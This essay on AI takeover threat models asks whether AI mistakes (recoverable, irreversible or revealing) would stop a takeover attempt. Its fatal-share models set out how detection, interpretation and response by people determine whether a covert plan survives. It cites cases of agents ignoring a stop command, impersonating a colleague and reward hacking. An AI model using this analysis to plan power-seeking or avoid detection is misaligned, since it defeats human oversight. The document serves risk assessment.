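# Which mistakes would stop an AI takeover: recoverable, irreversible and revealing errors

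## The reliability objection and three kinds of mistake

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems come to hold power over human affairs that people did not give them and cannot take back. Some versions are slow and unplanned, with firms and governments handing over one task after another until nobody can run things without AI. Others begin with a takeover attempt, in which one or more AI systems deliberately try to gain such power against the wishes of the people responsible for them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes much the same distinction between "accidental" and "adversarial" loss of control. It makes sense to ask whether an AI is competent enough to carry out its plan only in the adversarial kind, because the accidental kind involves no plan.

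The goal of such an attempt is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that no opponent could stop its holder. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Until an AI gains that advantage, people can still fight back, though perhaps with terrible losses. Gruetzemacher sorts loss-of-control scenarios by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and a decisive strategic advantage is roughly what separates the two.

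How an AI would take over is speculative. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) considers four routes. The AI might make itself indispensable to officials, or run a criminal enterprise for months or years without getting caught. It might behave well until robots no longer need human supply chains. Or it might compromise every computer on Earth at once. Each route would require the AI to get a great deal of work right.

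Present AI systems, however, make many mistakes. According to the reliability objection, an AI that errs at a normal rate could not complete a plan as long as a takeover. Witkin (2026), in *AI's Reliability Gap*, argues that models too unreliable to displace most white-collar workers are not going to "string together thousands, or even millions of high-precision, high-stakes executions". Skorburg agrees about the present but expects the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably to close eventually. The blogger titotal, in *The bullseye framework*, gives a different reason for expecting errors. Developers remove the flaws that hurt an AI's performance at its main job and leave the rest, much as Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories never made him lose a chess game. An AI would then be most flawed at tasks it wasn't built for, such as taking over the world, although titotal grants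 that developers may well train some of the abilities a takeover needs, such as strategic planning.

### A plan as a chain of steps

The simplest version of the objection assumes that a plan has N steps, all of them necessary, and that the AI gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The plan then succeeds with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps, and at 1,000 steps it is about 1 in 23,000. To have even odds over a million steps, the AI would need an error rate of no more than about one in 1.4 million steps.

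Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. His key quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failure per step, or per unit of time, given no failure so far. In the formula the hazard rate is constant at 1 − p per step, so an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work without failing has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

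The data came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, where Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the number does not describe how long an AI can work alone, and that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AIs barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI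 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they test were also getting harder to measure.

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length only partly reflects chance, because it also depends on which tasks the AI can do. METR gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The formula p^N gives every step the same chance of failure. But a plan made only of steps the AI does well could run much longer than the formula predicts, and a plan with even one step it cannot do would fail every time.

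It is still unclear whether the hazard rate is constant. A constant rate implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so success drops faster at first, and then more slowly, than a constant rate predicts. Ord concluded in 2026 that agents' hazard rates decline as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the same curve can appear when every task has a constant hazard and some tasks are harder than others, because the successes at long durations come mostly from the easier tasks. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs suggests, if anything, that hazards rise within a task, but it relies on assumptions that the data cannot verify.

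The formula also rests on a more basic assumption, that every wrong step ends the plan. Ord noticed this, and took the good fit of the constant-hazard model as a hint that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Agents can get better at recovering. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, with help from better reasoning. An agent that repairs its errors can make many of them and still finish. For such an agent, p should be the chance that a step does not end the plan, which may be far higher than the chance that the step is right.

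### Recoverable, irreversible and revealing mistakes

Engineers distinguish errors from failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which studies 95 failed runs of AI agents, defines an error as a deviation in a system's state and a failure as the system not delivering what it was supposed to. Many errors never become failures. For a takeover plan, it is useful to divide errors into three kinds: recoverable, irreversible and revealing.

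A recoverable mistake wastes time or resources, but the plan can still succeed. For example, a driver takes the wrong exit and arrives twenty minutes late, or an AI agent sends a malformed request to another program, gets an error message and sends a corrected one.

An irreversible mistake permanently removes something the plan needs. For example, a wedding photographer might wipe the memory card before copying the photos, which can't be retaken. An AI agent can make this kind of mistake with payments. Developers often let an agent return to a saved earlier state when something goes wrong, but Wang and colleagues point out that this restores only the agent, not the outside world. It doesn't bring back money the agent has already sent, and the restored agent may send the money again. A permanently lost payment is still a recoverable mistake if the plan has plenty of other money.

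A revealing mistake gives humans evidence of what the AI is doing or intends. An everyday example is sending a surprise party invitation to the guest of honour. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) describes an example involving AI. The director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs connected an agent to her real email, and it started deleting her messages. It ignored her when she tried to call it off, so she had to rush to the machine and shut it down herself. The agent may have had no scheme of its own, but the same mistake would have exposed an agent that did.

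A mistake cannot be both recoverable and irreversible, but it can be revealing along with either. That gives four combinations.

| | People get no evidence | People get evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan can continue** | A program fails and the AI reruns it | The AI does something suspicious and people explain it away |
| **The plan loses something for good** | The AI destroys a resource and nobody notices | The AI attacks openly and fails |

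The failed program delays the AI by only a few minutes, but an AI that has secretly set money aside might lose the only password to the account. That could end its plan, and nobody would ever learn that there was one. If attempts ever do fail this way, a count of known attempts will understate the total.

A real run illustrates the kind of suspicious act that people explain away. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Someone who found the renamed account might well suspect impersonation, but Wang and colleagues attribute it to a poor decision to rename an account when the agent could have searched the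 directory. Nobody in the run restored the old name, though doing so would have taken only a moment.

An open attack that fails is both a revealing and an irreversible mistake, because the attacker cannot regain the element of surprise. It may also serve as a warning shot, a failed or partial harmful act by an AI that alerts people to a larger danger. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) argues that faulty AIs could guarantee such warnings, and complains that writers on existential risk focus almost entirely on the best AI and its one critical attempt at takeover.

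### What a revealing mistake shows

"Evidence of what the AI is doing" may show only that something broke. It may also show that an AI misbehaved or, much more seriously, that an AI has hostile aims. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the next.

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes a bug at OpenAI that flipped the sign of the reward signal during training. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the bug pushed the model towards producing as much of it as possible. The model seemed to be misbehaving, but the cause was an error in the training code. In reward hacking, the AI itself misbehaves by getting a task scored as successful in a way its designers did not intend. This is common enough that METR searches its test runs for it, first with automatic flags and then with several human reviewers. Even a confirmed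 case does not show that the AI wants power, or anything beyond a good score.

Hostile aims are the hardest to establish, because confusion or a badly chosen training incentive could also explain nearly any single act. Informed people can disagree about the same behaviour. For example, Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reject the most alarming interpretation but grant that the systems still pose risks.

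How people respond to an incident depends on whether they think it was an accident or an attack. For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, automatic interventions that operators can quickly reset. Against an adversary, which would adapt to whatever people tried, he proposes planned escalation, from closer monitoring up to cutting off networks and computing power. An AI whose hostile act is mistaken for a bug may therefore lose one account but still be able to carry out the rest of its plan. Sometimes, though, an ordinary repair would be enough, since a technician who wipes a misbehaving server could end a plan without suspecting that one existed.

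### The same act in different surroundings

Whether a mistake is recoverable, irreversible or revealing depends on the circumstances as well as the act. Deleting a file that the plan depends on is irreversible only if there is no other copy. In the Meta case, the owner of the mailbox noticed the deletions at once because they were watching the agent. OpenAI's team noticed the flipped reward signal only after the training run had finished, because they had been asleep. A strange login may start an investigation in a quiet week but be ignored during an outage, when every system is producing them. Even during an outage, it may be investigated if an earlier scare has put everyone on alert.

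So even a very good table of error rates cannot show whether mistakes would stop a takeover. An agent that fails one task in five might be making mistakes that it could fix with another hour's work, or mistakes that would bring the police. The p^N calculation requires the fatal share, the fraction of all mistakes that end the plan, which depends on the AI's resources and the people around it as well as on how often it errs. Which mistakes should count against a takeover plan, and how strong is the reliability objection when only those count?

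## The view that ordinary unreliability rules out takeover

People who hold this view accept that AI can do remarkable things but doubt that it can do enough of them in a row to take over. In October 2026, Skorburg argued that AI can't reliably do everything it is capable of, and that this gap protects people against a sudden takeover for now. Skorburg draws on Witkin, who goes further and doubts that the gap will close soon.

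In *AI's Reliability Gap*, Witkin distinguishes capability, which is what an AI manages at its best, from reliability, which is what it does time after time. Witkin complains that most of the numbers people cite about AI progress measure capability. That is the right thing to measure for some purposes. For example, a mathematician looking for a proof can ask a model a hundred times and throw away ninety-nine bad answers. But an AI trying to compromise every computer on Earth at once probably gets only one attempt.

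### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two benchmark scores measure the difference. Pass@k is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. For a model that succeeds on 80% of attempts, pass@4 is 99.8% but pass^4 is 41%.

Witkin lists ten recent benchmarks of realistic work on which the best models do badly. On TaxBench, which uses real clients' tax questions, GPT-5.5 Pro has a pass@1 of about 78% and a pass^5 of about 29%. That is almost exactly 0.78^5, the result expected if every attempt at every question had an independent 78% chance of success. On τ-bench Banking, a test of customer support, GPT-5.5 has a pass@1 of about 37% and a pass^4 of about 21%. Independent attempts with equal chances of success would give a pass^4 of only 2%, so the model must be consistently solving many of the tasks and consistently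 failing many others. Trying again would therefore help a lot with the tax questions but much less with the banking tasks.

Models seem to do even worse on longer work. On LOCA-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 96% to 14.7% as the material it had to keep track of grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). On AA-Briefcase, which sets long office projects, the top score was 3%. Developers have released stronger models since, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found much the same problem in November. None of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from its own work.

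Witkin admits that nobody can confidently predict whether AI will stay unreliable. The main reason to expect that it will is that the effective computing power behind AI has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2022 without fixing the problem. Recent gains have also come largely from training on tasks with checkable answers, which Witkin doubts will help much outside mathematics and coding. Witkin then argues that an AI unable to do most office work could hardly take over the world.

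That last step is weaker than it looks, because office work and a takeover require different things. An agent that breaks a bank's refund policy fails the banking test, but it wouldn't need to follow refund policies to take over. But a takeover would also require many things that no office benchmark tests, and there is little reason to think AI is better at those.

### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

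Witkin's main evidence that more capable models aren't necessarily more reliable is a set of experiments by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they borrowed four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are.

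The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They had each agent attempt every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail 20% of the time and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well but could still fail when someone rephrased the request. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA it was not noticeably better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

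For each task, the consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1. If it improves until it succeeds half the time, its score drops to 0, and at 90% success it is still only 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way so that it would not simply repeat the accuracy figures. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten therefore scores lower than one that always fails, though it is far more dangerous because it is more likely to finish a plan. An agent's chance of finishing a plan can also rise a lot while its consistency score stays flat.

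Their results also come from only two benchmarks, each run with one software setup. They left the severity of failures out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity, but Witkin points out that GPT-5.5 committed medium- or high-severity violations on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%.

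### What the half-life model implies

In Ord's half-life model, requiring higher reliability sharply shortens the tasks an agent can handle. The model assumes a constant hazard rate, so an agent's chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T50), where T50 is its 50% time horizon. The longest task it can complete with probability p is T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5). Ord calculates that the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, as in 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

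The 50% horizon has grown faster than many people expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though this estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

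METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Progress was less impressive where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

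Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Under the half-life model, it would have a 99% chance of success only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less. Its chance of completing ten weeks' work would be about 1 in 1,000, and a working year of 2,000 hours about 1 in 10^15. Anyone who thinks a takeover would require a year of skilled work with no room for failure can find these numbers very reassuring.

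They would not stay reassuring for long if the trend continued. When horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that each extra nine of reliability would take about two more years. At 3.6 months per doubling, each would take about one year. At that rate, the agent's successors would have even odds of completing the year-long plan after about 20 months, and a 99% chance after about three and a half years. So even on the model most favourable to the objection, the protection could be temporary, as Skorburg expects.

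### If the hazard falls as the task goes on

Ord abandoned the constant hazard because of evidence from Hamilton (2026), who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival. The curve gives a success rate of 0.5^((t/T50)^κ). When κ is 1, this is the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, much as a child's risk of death drops sharply after infancy. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model tested, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. Bigger models had a lower hazard overall, but their hazard did not fall any faster during a task.

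In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord found the evidence for this decline convincing because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The decline has a large effect on the agent with a 40-hour horizon when κ is 0.6, the value around which Ord sees the models clustering.

| | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with a 90% chance of success | 6 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
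| Longest task with a 99% chance of success | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Chance of completing ten weeks' work | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 16 |
| Chance of completing a year's work | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 1,400 |

A falling hazard thus makes the agent much better at long plans but worse at short tasks that have to go right. Which effect matters more for a takeover depends on whether the plan mostly requires sustained work or getting a few critical moments right.

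Neither column is firm enough to rely on heavily. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord estimates that its 99% horizon is 20 times longer. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart would take more than 10,000 easy tasks. If Zhao is right that the apparent decline comes from mixing easy tasks with hard ones, 1 in 1,400 overstates the chance of success for an AI whose plan is one of the hard ones.

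The 40-hour figure is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time hardly changed. Horizons vary even more with the kind of work. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and a horizon of about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet at making coffee in the real world. A plan that needs several kinds of work may get stuck on the one the AI does worst.

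### Armies, drones and unlikely events

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes rogue agents seriously as a danger but doubts that they could overthrow governments by force. Steckler sees defeating an army as the main difficulty. An AI would have to capture existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or frighten armed forces into standing down.

Capturing weapons is hard because people guard and operate most of them, and few connect to the internet. The US military has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters and drones. Steckler argues that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's drones need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

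Armies could hand more of this over to AI, but Steckler expects them to do so slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. The delay would also give people time to become more alert to the risks of AI. Steckler grants that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but bases the argument on the "compounding unlikelihood" of overcoming them all.

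However, multiplying the chances of getting past each obstacle understates an AI's chance of getting past them all if whatever gets it past one also helps with the next. Steckler's three routes are also alternatives. If each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 27%. The physical details are more persuasive than the multiplication.

### When a failed step is a failed plan

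Most of these arguments, like the formula p^N, assume that one failed step makes the whole plan fail. Ord's half-life model assumes this, and so does Hamilton's curve, since survival analysis treats a failure as a death. Rabanser and colleagues don't need this assumption to measure reliability, but anyone who uses their results to argue against takeover does. Witkin also relies on it, because the "thousands, or even millions" of precise actions are an obstacle only if getting some of them wrong would make the takeover fail.

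The choice between pass^k and pass@k matters because a plan's chance of success depends on whether the AI can retry, even when the error rate per attempt stays the same. A plan of 1,000 steps, each with an 80% chance of success, will almost certainly fail if the AI gets one attempt per step. With up to ten attempts per step, it succeeds 99.99% of the time, provided that the AI notices its failures, each attempt is independent and a failure loses only time. Those conditions are generous, and the banking results suggest that some steps would fail every time.

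The premise has some support. METR scores a task after the agent has finished, so the failures come from mistakes the agent had a chance to fix but didn't. The premise is most plausible for the sudden takeover that concerns Skorburg, which would leave little time to try again, and much less plausible for an AI that runs a criminal enterprise for months and can replace a lost account the next day.

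Steckler's physical and military obstacles would remain even if AI never made a mistake, because helicopters would still need pilots and drones would still need launch crews. Those obstacles would weaken if armies automated their weapons, even with AI no more reliable than it is today.

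## The view that only irreversible and revealing mistakes count

On this view, most of the mistakes in AI reliability statistics matter little to a takeover, because the AI could recover from them. The only mistakes that count are irreversible ones and revealing ones that lead people to stop the AI.

An experiment with simulated robots illustrates how much the consequences of a mistake can matter. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, trained a robot arm to move objects around a table, with nobody to reset the scene when something went wrong. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. When they added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects went over the edge as often as before, but no run ended in permanent failure.

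### The fatal share

If an AI makes a mistake on each step with probability e, and a fraction f of its mistakes (the fatal share) end the plan, each step ends the plan with probability ef. A plan of N steps survives with probability (1 − ef)^N. When every mistake is fatal, f is 1 and this reduces to the p^N formula.

An AI that errs on 1% of steps would make about ten mistakes in a 1,000-step plan.

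| Mistakes that are fatal | Chance that the plan survives |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.00004 |
| One in ten | 0.37 |
| One in a hundred | 0.90 |

The AI is equally error-prone in every row. It has even odds when f is about 7%.

When ef is small, the formula is very close to exp(−efN), where efN is the expected number of fatal mistakes over the whole plan. The AI has an even chance of making no fatal mistakes when that number is about 0.7. Using the expected number also helps when it is unclear what counts as a step. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines the length of a task as the number of decisions, actions or interactions it requires. Someone could count a phone call as one step or as fifty, but the expected number of fatal mistakes in the call is the same either way.

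In a plan with a million steps and the same 1% error rate, the AI would make about 10,000 mistakes. It would have at least an even chance of succeeding only if no more than about 1 in 14,000 mistakes were fatal. So someone who agrees with Witkin that a takeover could require millions of precise actions can accept the correction and still expect mistakes to stop the attempt.

### What makes up the fatal share

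A mistake can be fatal because it is irreversible or because people respond to it. For a revealing mistake to end the plan, several things usually have to happen in turn, which gives

f = irreversible + revealing × noticed × read as hostile × acted on × sufficient.

The first two terms are shares of all mistakes. The rest are probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. "Sufficient" means that what people do is enough to stop the AI.

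Some mistakes are both irreversible and revealing, such as an open attack that fails. These should count once, as irreversible, because the plan would be over even if nobody noticed. The revealing term then covers only mistakes after which the plan could have continued if nobody had noticed.

For example, take some invented numbers and suppose that 2% of mistakes are irreversible, 21% are revealing and 1% are both. That leaves 20% that are only revealing. Suppose people notice half of these, interpret a fifth of the ones they notice as hostile, act on half of those, and stop the AI in half the cases where they act. The revealing mistakes then add 0.5 percentage points to the share of mistakes that end the plan, bringing it to 2.5%. With ten expected mistakes, the plan survives with probability 0.78. If people stopped the AI after every revealing mistake, the share would be 22% and the plan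 would survive with probability 0.11. The two cases differ only in how people respond to revealing mistakes.

The four probabilities are related, because people who have just had a scare are likely to watch more closely, suspect more and act faster. If a scare raised all four to 80%, the fatal share would be about 10% and the chance of survival would fall to 0.36.

The chain also leaves out people who end the plan by accident, like a technician who wipes a misbehaving server. In the original example, people notice half the revealing mistakes but take 80% of those for ordinary bugs. If 5% of their repairs happened to end the plan, this would add another 0.4 points to the fatal share, almost as much as deliberate action does. So even if people took all of an AI's mistakes for bugs, a repair could still end its plan.

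### A precedent in industrial safety

Safety engineers have a similar measure. The standard IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. A failure is dangerous if it would stop the system from closing the valve when needed. A failure is safe if, for example, it makes the valve close when nothing is wrong, which is annoying and expensive but doesn't burst the pipe.

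The International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary entry *safe failure fraction* (2016) defines the measure as the fraction of a device's random hardware failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected. Only undetected dangerous failures count against the device, so the counterpart of the fatal share is one minus the safe failure fraction. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, a complex component without a backup needs a safe failure fraction of at least 90% to qualify for the second of the standard's four safety levels, and at least 99% for the third.

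*Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2006) explains that the safety standard counts a detected dangerous failure as safe because it assumes staff will repair the fault at once and take precautions in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to an AI that catches its own mistake in time. But if people catch the mistake first, they may stop the takeover even though the AI could have fixed the error.

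Engineers have also found a problem with the safe failure fraction that applies to the fatal share. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a manufacturer could raise a device's fraction by adding inessential features that fail harmlessly. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* explains that the 2010 edition of the standard introduced a category of "no effect" failures to prevent this. Lundteigen and Rausand (2009) had already concluded in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* that the safe failure fraction was unnecessary, but the draft third edition from IEC (2025) keeps it.

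An AI's fatal share can likewise fall without changing its plan's chance of survival. Suppose an AI would make ten mistakes during a plan, of which one is fatal on average. Its fatal share is 10%. If it also made 90 harmless typing errors, its fatal share would drop to 1%, but the plan would still survive with probability 0.37. So a comparison of two AIs should use ef, the rate at which they make fatal mistakes, rather than their fatal shares alone.

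### What recoverable mistakes cost

Recoverable mistakes still matter because they give the AI more work to do, which gives people more time to discover it. Even if the AI redoes a step without error, an auditor might meanwhile read a log that exposes it, or an accountant might query a bill.

Suppose the chance of such a discovery is 0.0005 per step, and that discovery ends the plan. Let e and f both be 0.01. If the AI never repeats a step, a 1,000-step plan survives with probability

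(1 − 0.0001)^1,000 × (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 0.55.

If half of all the steps the AI takes are repeats, it needs 2,000 steps and survives with probability 0.30. Most of the drop in survival comes from chance discovery. Without that, the extra steps would lower the probability only from 0.90 to 0.82.

Repetition could be higher than this. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task requires from the number a run takes, and note that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations. At that ratio the plan would take 4,000 steps and survive with probability 0.09. *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents in a simulated survival world, provides some evidence of such repetition. Most agents eventually recovered from errors that produced an explicit error signal, but often only after extensive trial and error.

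Redoing work can therefore be more dangerous than the mistake that made it necessary. In the example, a mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal. If the AI then has to redo 100 steps, those steps add a risk of nearly 6%. The two risks are equal at about 17 redone steps.

A second attempt can also leave evidence. Wang and colleagues describe UndoBench, a test in which agents sometimes received no confirmation that an action had worked. Simply retrying duplicated the action's outside effects in 53% of trials. If the action was an unusual order, the supplier would receive it twice, which could raise more suspicion. Ordinary engineering can prevent much of this. In a different test, the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every request had an identifier that let the recipient recognise a repeat.

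How much the extra work matters depends on how the AI is likely to be discovered. Every repeated step adds risk if the main danger is someone noticing an individual action, but an AI that can redo a day's work in ten minutes adds very little risk by doing so if the main danger is a monthly audit. The calculation also treats the AI as a single agent, whereas there could be many agents, and discovering one could expose the rest.

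### Mistakes that do their damage later

The mistakes considered so far are either fatal or harmless as soon as they happen. Many real mistakes are neither at first. For example, an AI might write down the wrong delivery date and have a week to correct it before the lorry arrives.

Wang and colleagues model such cases with three states, which they call clean, contaminated and failed. An agent starts clean, and on each step it has a probability q of making an error that contaminates its work. Once contaminated, it recovers with probability r per step, fails irreversibly with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. With illustrative values of 0.03 for q and 0.05 for b, Wang and colleagues show that raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

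| Recovery rate per step (r) | Share of contaminations that end in failure | Chance of surviving 100 steps | Chance of being clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 33% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 17% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 9% | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The second column is the fatal share, b/(r + b), which in this model is the chance that a contamination causes failure before the agent recovers from it. So the fatal share depends on how quickly the agent repairs its errors as well as on what kind of errors they are. The first increases in r help most. Raising r from 0 to 0.05 almost triples the chance of survival, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.50 adds only 13 percentage points.

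When the recovery rate r is zero, more than half the surviving runs contain an error that has not yet done its damage. Because of this delay, the model gives the agent a slightly better chance of survival than the formula (1 − ef)^N. The formula ends the plan at the moment of the error, while the model gives the agent another 20 steps on average. With no recovery, the chance of survival is 0.11 in the model and 0.05 under the formula. When r is 0.25, the two nearly agree, at 0.64 and 0.61.

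Even quick recovery may not be enough over longer plans. After 1,000 steps, survival falls to about 1% with a recovery rate of 0.25 and about 7% with 0.50. Shaik and Venkataraman prove more generally that survival approaches zero as the number of steps grows if the chance of irreversible failure per step never drops below some fixed positive amount. A takeover plan would be finite, though, so this does not show that it would fail.

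The most doubtful part of the model is that it assumes the same recovery rate for every error. The agents in *ASIWorld* mostly recovered from errors when something alerted them, but they could overlook details when nothing did. One such detail was a door lock, which needs only two units of wood and one of stone and is explained on the same page of the agents' guide as the shelter. An agent may therefore recover quickly from a rejected request but never from a forgotten lock. If half of an agent's errors have a recovery rate of 0.50 and the other half have a rate of zero, the average is 0.25, for which the table gives a fatal share of 17%. The true figure is 55%, because every error in the second half eventually causes failure.

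Recovery may also become harder over time. *Recoverability Has a Law* (2026) warns that corrections can change an agent's memory and other stored information in ways that affect its later behaviour. When this happens, the paper's mathematical rule for recovery holds over short periods but not over the days or weeks that an autonomous agent might run.

### If mistakes come in clusters

Real mistakes tend to cluster, but the formula (1 − ef)^N treats them as independent, each with the same chance of being fatal. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents doing software engineering got 40.4% of steps wrong immediately after a wrong step, but only 3.0% after a correct one. On computer-use tasks, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%.

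Some of this may reflect difficult stretches of a task, where any agent would make several mistakes in a row. But errors probably also cause further errors. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and others, who inserted wrong outputs into a model's record of its earlier work and found that its later accuracy fell.

Clustering raises the overall error rate. If the chance of a mistake depended only on the step before, the software figures would imply that nearly 5% of steps were wrong and that these mistakes came in runs averaging 1.7 steps. But for a given number of mistakes, clustering makes little difference to survival as long as each mistake has its own small chance of being fatal. It could matter much more for discovery, because an administrator who ignores one strange login may well investigate five in an hour.

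An AI may keep making the same kind of mistake. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a catalogue of failures from 83 models, in which most belong to just a few of 17 categories. A recurring weakness might lead an AI to make the same harmless mistake hundreds of times, or it might ruin the AI's plan the first time it causes a mistake.

This can make the formula underestimate the AI's chances. Suppose that 10% of mistakes are fatal on average and the AI makes about ten. If each has a separate 10% chance of being fatal, the plan survives with probability 0.37. Suppose instead that every mistake is fatal in one plan out of ten and none is fatal in the other nine. The average fatal share is the same, but about 90% of plans survive. An average over many AIs or plans could therefore hide the fact that fatal mistakes are concentrated in a few of them.

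### If the fatal share changes

The arithmetic still works if the fatal share changes during a plan, provided that f is the average over all the mistakes in the plan. But people may have to estimate f from the easy part. Suppose 1% of mistakes are fatal during 900 quiet steps, and 50% are fatal during 100 final steps in which the AI acts openly. With the usual error rate of 1%, the plan survives with probability 0.55. Someone who had studied only the quiet steps would predict 0.90.

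The share could also change with the length of the plan. A related debate about language models is useful here. The computer scientist Yann LeCun applied the p^N argument to long texts, with each token as a step. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, and that the model gets better at predicting the rest as the text goes on. They replace the single error rate with two:

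P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where n is the number of tokens, k is the number of key ones, and e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on the others. They expect k to grow more slowly than n, and perhaps to stop growing altogether. If so, a much longer text need not be much less reliable.

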